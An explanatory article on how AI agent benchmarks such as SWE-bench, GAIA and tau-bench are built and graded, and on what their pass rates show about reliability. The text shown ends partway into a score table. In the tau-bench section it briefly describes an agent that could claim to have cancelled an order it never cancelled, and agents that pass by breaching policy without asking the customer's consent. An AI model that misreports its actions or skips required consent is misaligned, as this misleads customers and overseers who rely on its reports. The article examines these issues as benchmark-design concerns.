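# What pass rates on GAIA, tau-bench and SWE-bench show about the reliability of AI agents

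## Agent benchmarks, pass rates and reliability

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check on each result. Its main figure is the pass rate, the average share of tasks that an agent passes in a single attempt. Companies advertise new models with these figures. A pass rate of 90% means that the agent will do the job nine times out of ten only if several assumptions about the test, the agent and the job hold, and researchers have examined each of them.

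*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 widely used agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and tau-bench.

- Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, a project of Princeton University and the University of Chicago, collected 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to change a project's code so that the problem goes away, and software tests decide whether it has.
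- Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, a project of Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, wrote 466 research questions that people find simple but tedious. Each has one short correct answer, which the agent has to match.
- Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built tau-bench at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The agent serves a customer of an online shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer.

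### The model and its scaffold

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of functions it may call. The model replies with a message, or with the name of a function and the values to pass to it. The scaffold runs the function, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The loop continues until the task ends or the agent reaches a limit, which is 30 actions in tau-bench.

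A test of an agent is always a test of a model and a scaffold working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says in its definitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, mentions two scaffolds for the model: OpenAI's own Codex and that of Devin, a coding agent from another company. The model forms a different agent with each scaffold, and the two agents may well get different scores. For this reason, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, vary the model, the scaffold and the benchmark separately when they compare results.

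### One trial, from instruction to percentage

A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. Yao and colleagues published the complete log of a tau-bench trial in which the agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have since replaced.

The agent starts with a policy document and 15 tools for the shop's database. The simulated customer has a written instruction that the agent never sees. In this task the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting is in stock, he will accept one without a backlight. The instruction also describes Rossi as detail-oriented and says he wants everything settled in one go.

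Rossi opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for an email address to confirm who he is. Rossi would rather not share it and offers his name and zip code, which the agent uses to look up his customer number. Rossi then describes the keyboard he wants. The agent retrieves the order, which is marked "delivered", and then the list of keyboards. His first choice is out of stock, so the agent offers two others, and he picks the one without a backlight. The agent sets out the details, Rossi confirms them, and the agent calls the exchange function for the keyboard only. The database now shows a refund of $3.17 and lists the order as "exchange requested".

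That call has already made the trial fail, because under the shop's policy an agent may use the exchange function only once per order, after collecting all the items the customer wants to exchange. When Rossi brings up the thermostat, the agent finds a suitable one in stock, gets his confirmation and calls the function again. This call returns an error because a non-delivered order cannot be exchanged. The agent hands the case to a human colleague with a note that the order's status is "delivered", which is no longer true.

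A grader is the automatic check that marks a trial as passed or failed. The tau-bench grader compares the final database with the one that the correct action, here a single exchange of both items, would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's messages for required facts, such as a price. In this trial the two databases differ, so the score is 0, with no partial credit for the keyboard.

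The published pass rate is an average over trials that are each scored one or zero. Yao and colleagues ran at least three trials on each of tau-bench's 115 retail tasks, calculated the share of passes for each task, and averaged those shares. GPT-4o's average was 61.2%. That figure doesn't show how an agent could fail, such as by exchanging a keyboard too early, or that a failed trial might have left the customer half satisfied.

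### Who uses the scores

Developers cite benchmark scores when they announce models. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra gave a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for an earlier model. When GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported the company's figure of a 5.2-point gain on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a table comparing its results with those of rival models. Most of the benchmarks in these announcements are newer than GAIA, tau-bench and SWE-bench, but the kind of figure is the same.

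Buyers can use benchmark scores to help decide which models to pay for. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models by a composite of benchmark scores and lists their cost per task. In mid-2026 the firm's tests included one from tau-bench's successor, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Companies that build their own scaffolds also track the scores, but don't always learn much from them. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describes developers who see a composite score move by a few points and don't know why.

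Forecasters are interested in the trend in pass rates. Mialon and colleagues called GAIA a "milestone" and linked it to t-AGI, meaning a system that, on most tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t to do them. People took about 6 minutes to answer the simplest GAIA questions and 17 minutes to answer the most complex, so a system that solved GAIA would mark a point on the t-AGI time scale.

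AI laboratories also consult test results when they decide how to release a model, though not necessarily results from these three benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, has separate sections on the evaluations OpenAI used to judge the model's biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities.

### Capability and reliability

Some of these readers need to know an agent's capability, which is what it can do at least some of the time. Others need to know its reliability, which is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does what it can do. A laboratory worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a model can carry one out at all, so one success in twenty attempts may be enough. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds needs to know what happens when the agent fails.

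Suppose that two agents each make ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and each passes 60% of its trials. The steady agent always passes the same six tasks and always fails the other four. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of passing any task on each attempt. A shop could give the steady agent the six kinds of request it handles and leave the rest to staff, but it could not safely leave the erratic agent unsupervised on any of the ten.

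The erratic agent can be more useful than the steady one if somebody can easily check each result and have the agent try again. On any of the ten tasks, five independent attempts by the erratic agent will include at least one success about 99% of the time, while the steady agent will still fail four of the tasks however often it tries.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that distinguishes a steady agent from an erratic one. It computes (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averages the results over all tasks. The steady agent, which always passes or always fails a given task, scores 1. The erratic agent, which has a success rate of 0.6 on every task, scores 0.04. An agent that failed every trial would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the pass rate.

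This kind of consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues draw from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures have serious consequences. Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter, for instance when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a database returns its columns in another order. Predictability means that the agent estimates its own chances accurately, so that it gets about 80% of tasks right when it reports 80% confidence. They define safety narrowly, as how much damage the agent does when it breaks a rule. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide catastrophes that an agent causes only 1% of the time. A pass rate also hides differences in severity, since it counts a badly formatted answer and a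 deleted database as one failure each.

Engineers who build agents already treat the two questions differently. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with hard tasks that the agent mostly fails, to see what it can learn to do. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, the same tasks are used to routinely check that nothing has broken, and the pass rate should stay close to 100%.

### Validity, and what has to hold

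Validity is how well a score supports a claim based on it, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test. The 61.2% is good evidence that GPT-4o, in one scaffold, passed that share of trials on those 115 tasks, but much weaker evidence of how the same agent would serve customers in a real shop.

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a valid agent benchmark. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it has done the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Both conditions concern the benchmark itself. A reader has to make five inferences to get from "passed the grader" to "will do this job dependably", and some of them concern much more than the benchmark.

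1. The grader is right. A false pass is a wrong or incomplete result that the grader accepts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return an order without asking the customer first, in breach of the policy, and still pass. A false fail is an acceptable result that the grader rejects. Anthropic describes one from tau-bench's successor, in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did.

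2. The agent did not have the answer from memory. Contamination is the exposure of a model to a test's tasks or answers during training. The human-written fixes for SWE-bench's problems sit in public code repositories, where anyone collecting training data can pick them up. The makers of GAIA withheld the answers to 300 of their 466 questions, which lowers the risk without removing it.

3. The result repeats. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one pass may be luck. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter score for this reason, pass^k, the chance that all of k trials at a task pass.

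4. The tasks resemble the work. Tau-bench's shop sells 50 products under rules that its makers simplified on purpose. SWE-bench covers popular, comparatively well-kept projects in one programming language. GAIA asks for web browsing but never for posting a comment or booking a meeting. An employer's tasks may be messier than any of these, or just different.

5. The simulated user resembles people. This inference matters only for tests like tau-bench, but there it matters a good deal. The simulated Yusuf Rossi had settled preferences, answered every question and never lost patience. Yao and colleagues note that a model in this role may reason poorly or forget things; they also observe that real customers vary widely in skill and knowledge, and that the agent has to cope with all of them.

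False fails and impossible tasks lower the pass rate below what the agent can do, while false passes and memorised answers raise it above. On a single benchmark these errors may partly cancel out, so the published figure can be about right despite them. A buyer can't correct for them by subtracting a standard amount from every score, because the size of each error depends on the benchmark and can change with the model. For example, a new model may have seen answers in training that its predecessor had not.

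## SWE-bench: repairing real software, graded by tests

SWE-bench builds its tasks from open-source projects' public records of repairs. Someone who finds a fault in a program, or wants a new feature, posts a description called an issue. A contributor then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the official code. Careful contributors also add tests, which are short programs that check that the code behaves as it should. A merged pull request can therefore supply a problem, an accepted solution, and a way to check other solutions.

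### From a pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from the 12 Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which left about 11,400. A script then separated the changes to the tests from the other changes in each pull request. The other changes became the reference fix, the human-written code change that resolved the issue.

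Next they ran the tests on the old code, with and without the reference fix. They dropped a candidate if no test went from failing to passing, or if the software would not install. They also tried to drop candidates whose tests call a function that the reference fix introduced, since an agent could hardly guess the function's name from the issue. These steps left the 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the complete code from before the fix. It does not see the reference fix, the new tests or any discussion from after the contributor began work. The average issue has 195 words and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, so much of the job is finding the right place to make a change. The median reference fix alters only about 15 lines in a single function.

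Two sets of tests decide the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is in, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the reference fix, so they check whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The grader restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's change and runs both sets of tests. Every test must pass, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. A change scores 0 if the grader cannot apply it or if it passes only 51 of 52 tests.

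### One task from issue to verdict

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, can read tables from QDP files, which are plain-text files of data for plotting. A user reported that it accepted QDP commands only in capitals, although the QDP program itself accepts either case and many people type these files by hand. The issue included a two-line file that began with "read serr 1 2", a command about the error values in columns 1 and 2. The user wanted the file to load as a table, but Astropy rejected that line as unrecognised.

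The function recognises a command by matching each line against a search pattern that contains the word READ followed by SERR or TERR. The reference fix keeps the pattern but makes the matching ignore case. It also makes the function accept the missing-value marker, "NO", in lower case. One hidden test must go from failing to passing, and eight must keep passing.

Jimenez and colleagues published an attempt at this task by Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The model found the pattern and rewrote it in lower case. The new pattern matched the user's example but not the files in capitals that had worked before. The change failed the fail-to-pass test and some of the existing tests, so the task counted as unresolved.

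In the 2023 experiments, a model received the issue and a selection of files and wrote its change in one go, without running anything, so Claude 2 was not working as an agent here. An agent that could run Astropy's existing tests would have had a good chance of noticing the damage.

A change can score 0 for several reasons. In one experiment, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the reference fix edits, and 1,078 of its changes were well-formed enough to apply. Of these, 110 resolved the issue, 26 solved the problem but broke something else, 35 got some of the fail-to-pass tests to pass, 471 had no effect that the tests could detect, and 436 solved nothing and broke working code. The last two groups both score 0, but a maintainer would much rather receive a change with no detectable effect than one that breaks working code.

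### SWE-bench Verified

A contributor writes tests to check one particular change, so other changes that are just as good may fail them. An issue may also be too vague for anyone to know what its author wanted. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of the benchmark, to deal with both problems.

To filter the tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, chosen at random, with three developers per task (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The developers rated from 0 to 3 how vague each issue was and to what extent its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major fault. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% in total. From the roughly 540 left, it took as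 many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500.

One of the tasks that survived comes from SymPy, an algebra library. The issue shows the function kernS crashing on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that kernS handles exactly that expression. The request is hard to misunderstand, and the test accepts any fix that produces the right result.

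OpenAI acknowledges that such a strict filter probably removed some good tasks too. With the best open-source scaffold that OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Some of the increase is because Verified has a larger share of quick tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. A score on Verified therefore cannot be compared with one on the full set.

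The 500 tasks are less varied than their number suggests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that nearly half the tasks come from Django and more than 80% from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project could finish most of the tasks quickly.

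| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the reference fix |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

Only three tasks were estimated to take more than four hours. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a much smaller task from Django, whose username check accepted names ending with a line break. The reference fix replaces one symbol in each of two lines.

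The estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to justify correcting the table, and as Brand and Denain point out, it is unclear how well the engineers knew the projects. Even if every estimate were doubled or tripled, most of Verified would still be small repairs, so a high score is little evidence of how an agent would handle a larger job.

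### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a project of the data company Scale AI, to be a harder test. They noted that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified require changing only one or two lines. Pro excludes tasks whose reference fix is 10 lines or shorter, and its average fix changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. It covers JavaScript, TypeScript and Go as well as Python, and no project contributes more than 100 tasks.

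Its 1,865 tasks are split into three sets. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks, which come from 11 open-source projects. Scale keeps 858 similar tasks from 12 other projects secret so it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The last 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups, and Scale publishes scores on these but not the code. All the open-source projects have licences that restrict commercial reuse of their code, which Deng and colleagues hope will discourage companies from training on it.

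Scale's staff wrote task descriptions instead of using the original issues unchanged. They searched each project's history for a change that resolved a problem, then based the description on whatever messages and discussions they could find. They added a list of requirements and the names of any new functions the tests expect.

One task comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book ever published. Its BookWorm component gets book information from Amazon and an ISBN database, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback. The requirements specify the name of the function that fetches the data, the fields to save, and what to do if Google returns several matches for one ISBN (log a warning and save nothing).

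GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, resolved 25.9% of the public tasks when given the requirements and names, but 8.4% when given the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false fails. False fails probably explain a large part of it, but the requirements also tell the agent what to build. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an agent that built the right thing under the wrong name from one that never worked out what to build.

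Agents did worse on the start-ups' code. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale considers the private scores a more realistic measure of how agents handle code they have never seen. But the start-ups' tasks may also be harder, so comparing the public tasks with the secret open-source ones would better isolate the effect of unfamiliar code. A much smaller test from September, Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), also uses private company code, for jobs such as billing and tax calculation. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, resolved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unusually hard task can change that figure a lot.

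Other successors change the source of the tasks. SWE-bench Live adds freshly collected issues, which are less likely to be in a model's training data. Multi-SWE-bench has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, none of them Python. SWE-bench Multimodal uses issues that contain images, such as a screenshot of a badly drawn chart.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the original tasks, the best result in Jimenez and colleagues' main experiment. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20%, and from then on developers mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the later figures in the table were reported by the developers themselves and collected by TechInformed, R&D World (2026), GMagazine and Morph, a company that sells coding tools.

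| Date | Model | Verified | Pro (public tasks) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | – | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Best at the time | 74.9% | – | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | GPT-5, medium effort | – | 23.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – | TechInformed |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | R&D World |
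| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | R&D World |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% | GMagazine |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 89.9% | Morph |

In February 2026, OpenAI observed that the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It investigated why, found many faulty tasks and signs of memorised answers, and stopped reporting the benchmark. Four months later, however, the best score was 95.5%. At 96.0%, Claude Opus 5 failed only about 20 of the 500 tasks, so the benchmark can barely distinguish good models from better ones. According to All Things How, the score rose between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 by one point, or five tasks, on Verified and from 64.3% to 69.2% on Pro.

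Progress on Pro looks much faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the starting figure exaggerates the gain. It equals GPT-5's score in a set of runs that Deng and colleagues limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits and 42.7% in the same paper's main results, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the gain is still very large, but it is more than a third smaller than the reported one.

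The scaffold also affects the scores. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% on Verified with a custom scaffold, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, compared with the 57.6% DeepSeek had published using another scaffold. For this reason, Scale runs every model on its Pro leaderboard in the same scaffold. When Morph read that leaderboard on September 14, 2026, the top score was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, with its 89.9%, eight days later. The 28-point gap therefore reflects both a newer model and a different set-up, and separating the two effects would require running Opus 5.5 in Scale's scaffold.

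Independent runs can also differ in what the agent can look up. The human solution is in the project's later history and on its public website. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch deletes all history from after the issue and cuts off network access in its own runs.

Fewer companies now lead their announcements with these scores. OpenAI recommended Pro when it stopped using Verified, but withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba, Google, Xiaomi and Zhipu were still publishing Verified scores, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard, and Anthropic published scores on both Verified and Pro into the summer. In the autumn, Morph's list of Pro scores reported by developers included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max (67.7%) and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (62.1%). But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet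 5.5* (2026), from late September, leads its summary with a coding score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model reached 70.6% and its predecessor 10.3%.

### What the format leaves out

An agent on SWE-bench can't ask what a vague issue means, as an engineer could. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests for one another, often over long exchanges that the issue text only begins. SWE-bench Verified removes vague issues, and SWE-bench Pro writes out the requirements. Both changes make the grading fairer, but they also remove the part of the job in which an engineer finds out what somebody wants.

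DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, instead gives the agent a brief prompt. People wrote its problems and tests from scratch, so there is no existing pull request to copy, and the tests are meant to accept many different solutions. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. On Pro, Opus 4.8 did better, with 69.2% to GPT-5.5's 58.6%. The scaffolds also differ, so the prompts may not explain the reversal. Still, a company that chose between the two models by their Pro scores could easily have picked the one that handles its style of request worse.

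SWE-bench also lacks code review. It only runs the tests, whereas a maintainer of a real project reads a proposed change and may ask for improvements before merging it. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a function crashed on true-or-false data. Claude 2 fixed this by writing a new helper function to convert the data to numbers. The reference fix gets the same result by setting an option on a function the code already called. Both changes pass the tests, but Claude 2's adds code that the project did not need.

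Some newer benchmarks try to grade the quality of code. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, has one score for working solutions and another that also takes account of design. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score for working solutions, 56.8%, but only 15.9% once design counted, while Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% for working solutions and took the lead with 29.1% once design counted (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*). Fable 5 also scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, which holds code to production standards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The tasks differ from Pro's, so the gap between these scores and 80% does not measure how much bad code passes Pro's tests.

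*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combines several of these changes. Working engineers wrote its 100 requests. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The grader gives partial credit but also checks strictly for faults that would make a maintainer reject the change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference too small for the test to show which is better. Each of the seven models attempted every task five times, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit all five times. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so that figure would be lower on ordinary work.

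Most software work goes into maintaining code that will keep changing, and a fix that works today can make next year's changes harder. SWE-bench grades each change once and then discards it, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier work. The agent also doesn't have to write tests that would show whether a later change had broken its fix. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has longer tasks, though each is still a single task. Agents used an average of 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt and solved fewer than 30% of the 20 tasks. Deng and colleagues want future benchmarks to measure maintainability, code review and the handling of conflicting changes, among other things.

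## tau-bench: serving a simulated customer under company rules

On tau-bench, the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them, whereas on SWE-bench it receives the whole request at the start. The tau-bench agent must also refuse anything company rules forbid. Yao and colleagues built tau-bench because most earlier tests of agents had neither a person to question nor rules to follow.

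### Who sees what

In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 simulated the customer. The simulated customer and the agent each have information that the other lacks, and neither has access to the answer key.

| | Agent | Simulated user | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Only through its tools | No | Compares the final contents |
| Company policy | Yes | No | No |
| Customer's instruction | No | Yes | No |
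| Messages | Yes | Yes | Searches the agent's messages for required facts |
| Answer key | No | No | Yes |

The simulated user reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls. If the agent says it has cancelled an order when it has not, the simulated user will probably thank it and end the conversation, and only the database will show that the order was not cancelled.

The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail agent can cancel or change orders that have not shipped, and arrange returns and exchanges for those that have arrived. Seven of its 15 tools change the database, and the others mostly look things up. The airline agent books, changes and cancels flights. Its rules are more complicated. For instance, the free baggage allowance depends on both the customer's membership tier and the cabin. Both policies require the agent to describe any change to the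 database and get a clear "yes" from the customer before making it.

### Building a task with one right outcome

Yao and colleagues built each domain in three stages. They first designed the database structure, the tools and the policy by hand, then used GPT-4 to write code that filled the databases with invented records. The shop got 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline got 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

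In the third stage they wrote the customers' instructions and the answer keys, again by hand. The grader compares the final database with a single correct version, so each instruction must allow only one correct outcome. For example, if a customer wants a refund and the policy allows either a gift card or the original credit card, the instruction must make clear which one to use. Otherwise, one agent may choose the gift card and another the credit card, and one of them will fail even though both served the customer properly.

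To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues had an agent attempt the task, then read the conversation and rewrote the instruction wherever it had left the simulated user free to choose. They repeated this until the policy allowed only one outcome. This is why Yusuf Rossi's instruction specified which keyboard he would accept if his first choice was out of stock. Allowing only one outcome makes automatic grading possible, but it also excludes customers who have not made up their minds, and helping them is a large part of a shop assistant's work.

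### The grading rule

The grader multiplies its two checks to get the score for a trial, called the reward:

reward = (the final database matches) × (the agent stated the required information)

The agent has to pass both checks, each of which is scored 1 or 0. If the answer key lists no required information, the agent automatically gets a 1 on the second check.

One of the retail tasks needs both checks. Mei Davis has received an order and wants to return a water bottle. She also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save.

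Under the shop's policy, an order with a return request cannot also have an exchange request, so she has to choose. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The answer key therefore contains one database change (the return of the water bottle) and two pieces of text, "54.04" and "41.64".

An agent that returns the bottle and gives Davis both figures scores 1 × 1 = 1. If it returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04, it scores 1 × 0 = 0, even though Davis gets the outcome she would have chosen. An agent that makes the exchange fails the first check whatever it tells her. The second check only searches for text, so "about $54" would fail, and both figures attached to the wrong options would pass.

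The first check ignores how the agent reached the final database, so it doesn't penalize agents that look things up in a different order or ask more questions. But it also misses policy breaches, such as returning the bottle without Davis's "yes". Yao and colleagues therefore call a reward of 1 necessary but not sufficient for success. Some answer keys are wrong, however, so an agent can also succeed without getting a reward of 1. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton University leaderboard page, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or wording.

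### Scores on the original version

GPT-4o had the best results in the 2024 paper, with 61.2% in retail and 35.2% in airline. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25%, so if eight customers made the same request, a shop could expect the agent to serve all eight correctly only about a quarter of the time.

By early 2025, several newer models had scored higher than GPT-4o on the retail tasks. *TAU-bench Retail*, another Princeton leaderboard, listed GPT-4.5 at 70.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 68.7%. Each had attempted the 115 tasks once, so the difference was two tasks. The GPT-4.5 run cost $1,135 and the Claude run cost $41.

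### tau2-bench: the customer also has tools

In the original benchmark, the customer can only talk. Someone who calls technical support also has to do things, such as restart a phone or change a setting, and the support agent has to explain how. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025), also from Sierra, added this kind of work. It kept the shop and the airline and added a telecom company.

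The telecom agent has 13 tools for the company's customer records and phone lines. The simulated customer has 30 tools for an imaginary phone, 15 that read its state and 15 that change it. If the customer cannot use mobile data abroad, the agent may have to enable roaming on the line while the customer turns off airplane mode. The agent cannot operate the phone and learns what is on the screen only if the customer reports it.

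The set-up is formally a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Two players take turns acting on a shared world, each can see only part of it, and a single score at the end depends on the state they produced together.

A program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults, each with three pieces of code. For airplane mode, the first piece switches the mode on, the second solves the problem by switching it off, and the third checks that the phone has service again. The program combines faults and confirms that all the solution steps together repair the phone and that no smaller set of them does. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose 114 with two to nine faults each.

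The telecom grader runs only the final checks, so the agent may get the phone working by any method. Tasks therefore don't need a single correct final database, but the grader doesn't examine anything else the agent changed.

GPT-4.1 scored 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. To find out why telecom was so hard, Barres and colleagues gave the agent all the tools, including the customer's, and a written summary of the problem. Working alone, GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, scored 25 points higher. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having to guide the customer. But even alone, both models did worse on longer repairs than on shorter ones, so communication was not the only problem.

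Some telecom tasks describe the customer's character. One customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and comfortable with a phone, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds phones difficult. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the instruction described no character, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. The scores were therefore affected by a detail that the test's designers could easily have left out.

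The phone also makes the simulated user more reliable, because the user reports what a tool returns instead of making it up. Annotators read 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The simulated user made a mistake serious enough to prevent success in 12% of the retail conversations, 13% of the airline ones and 6% of the telecom ones. At the retail rate, even a perfect agent would fail about one trial in eight.

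### tau3-bench: bank documents and phone calls

Sierra released tau3-bench on March 18, 2026, according to Barres's *news* page. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains. Of these, 97 are in a new banking domain, according to EvalScope's *tau3 bench*.

The shop's agent can read its whole policy before the customer writes anything, but the bank's agent has to search for the rules it needs in 698 documents about 21 kinds of product. It also has to find some of its tools this way, because only the documents mention them. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a customer who disputes a payment. The agent may have to find the right dispute policy, work out whether the customer should get provisional credit, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue the credit, in the correct order. An average task involves 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking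 AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026).

At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the best pass rate was only 40%. Finding the right documents was therefore a smaller obstacle than understanding the rules and carrying them out.

Tau3-bench also has a voice version, in which the simulated customer speaks. The customer may have an accent, call from a noisy café over a bad connection, or interrupt. Sierra tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI and compared them with text models.

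| Set-up, March 2026 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Text, with reasoning before each reply | about 85% |
| Text, without reasoning | about 54% |
| Voice, clean audio and no interruptions | 31–51% |
| Voice, realistic calls | 26–38% |

The most common problem came at the start of the call. If the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, it could not confirm the customer's identity, and everything after that failed. In May, Barres wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models without reasoning. The best result on clean audio supports this, but the results on realistic calls do not.

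The third change was a set of more than 75 fixes to the old tasks, correcting wrong expected actions, removing ambiguities and tightening the grading. Many of the fixes came from an audit by Amazon, and Anthropic contributed several.

### Scores up to late 2026

Telecom, once the hardest domain, is now nearly solved. Banking is still far from solved, but its best score has doubled since March.

| Domain | Date | Model | Score | Source |
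|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (tau) | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Yao and colleagues |
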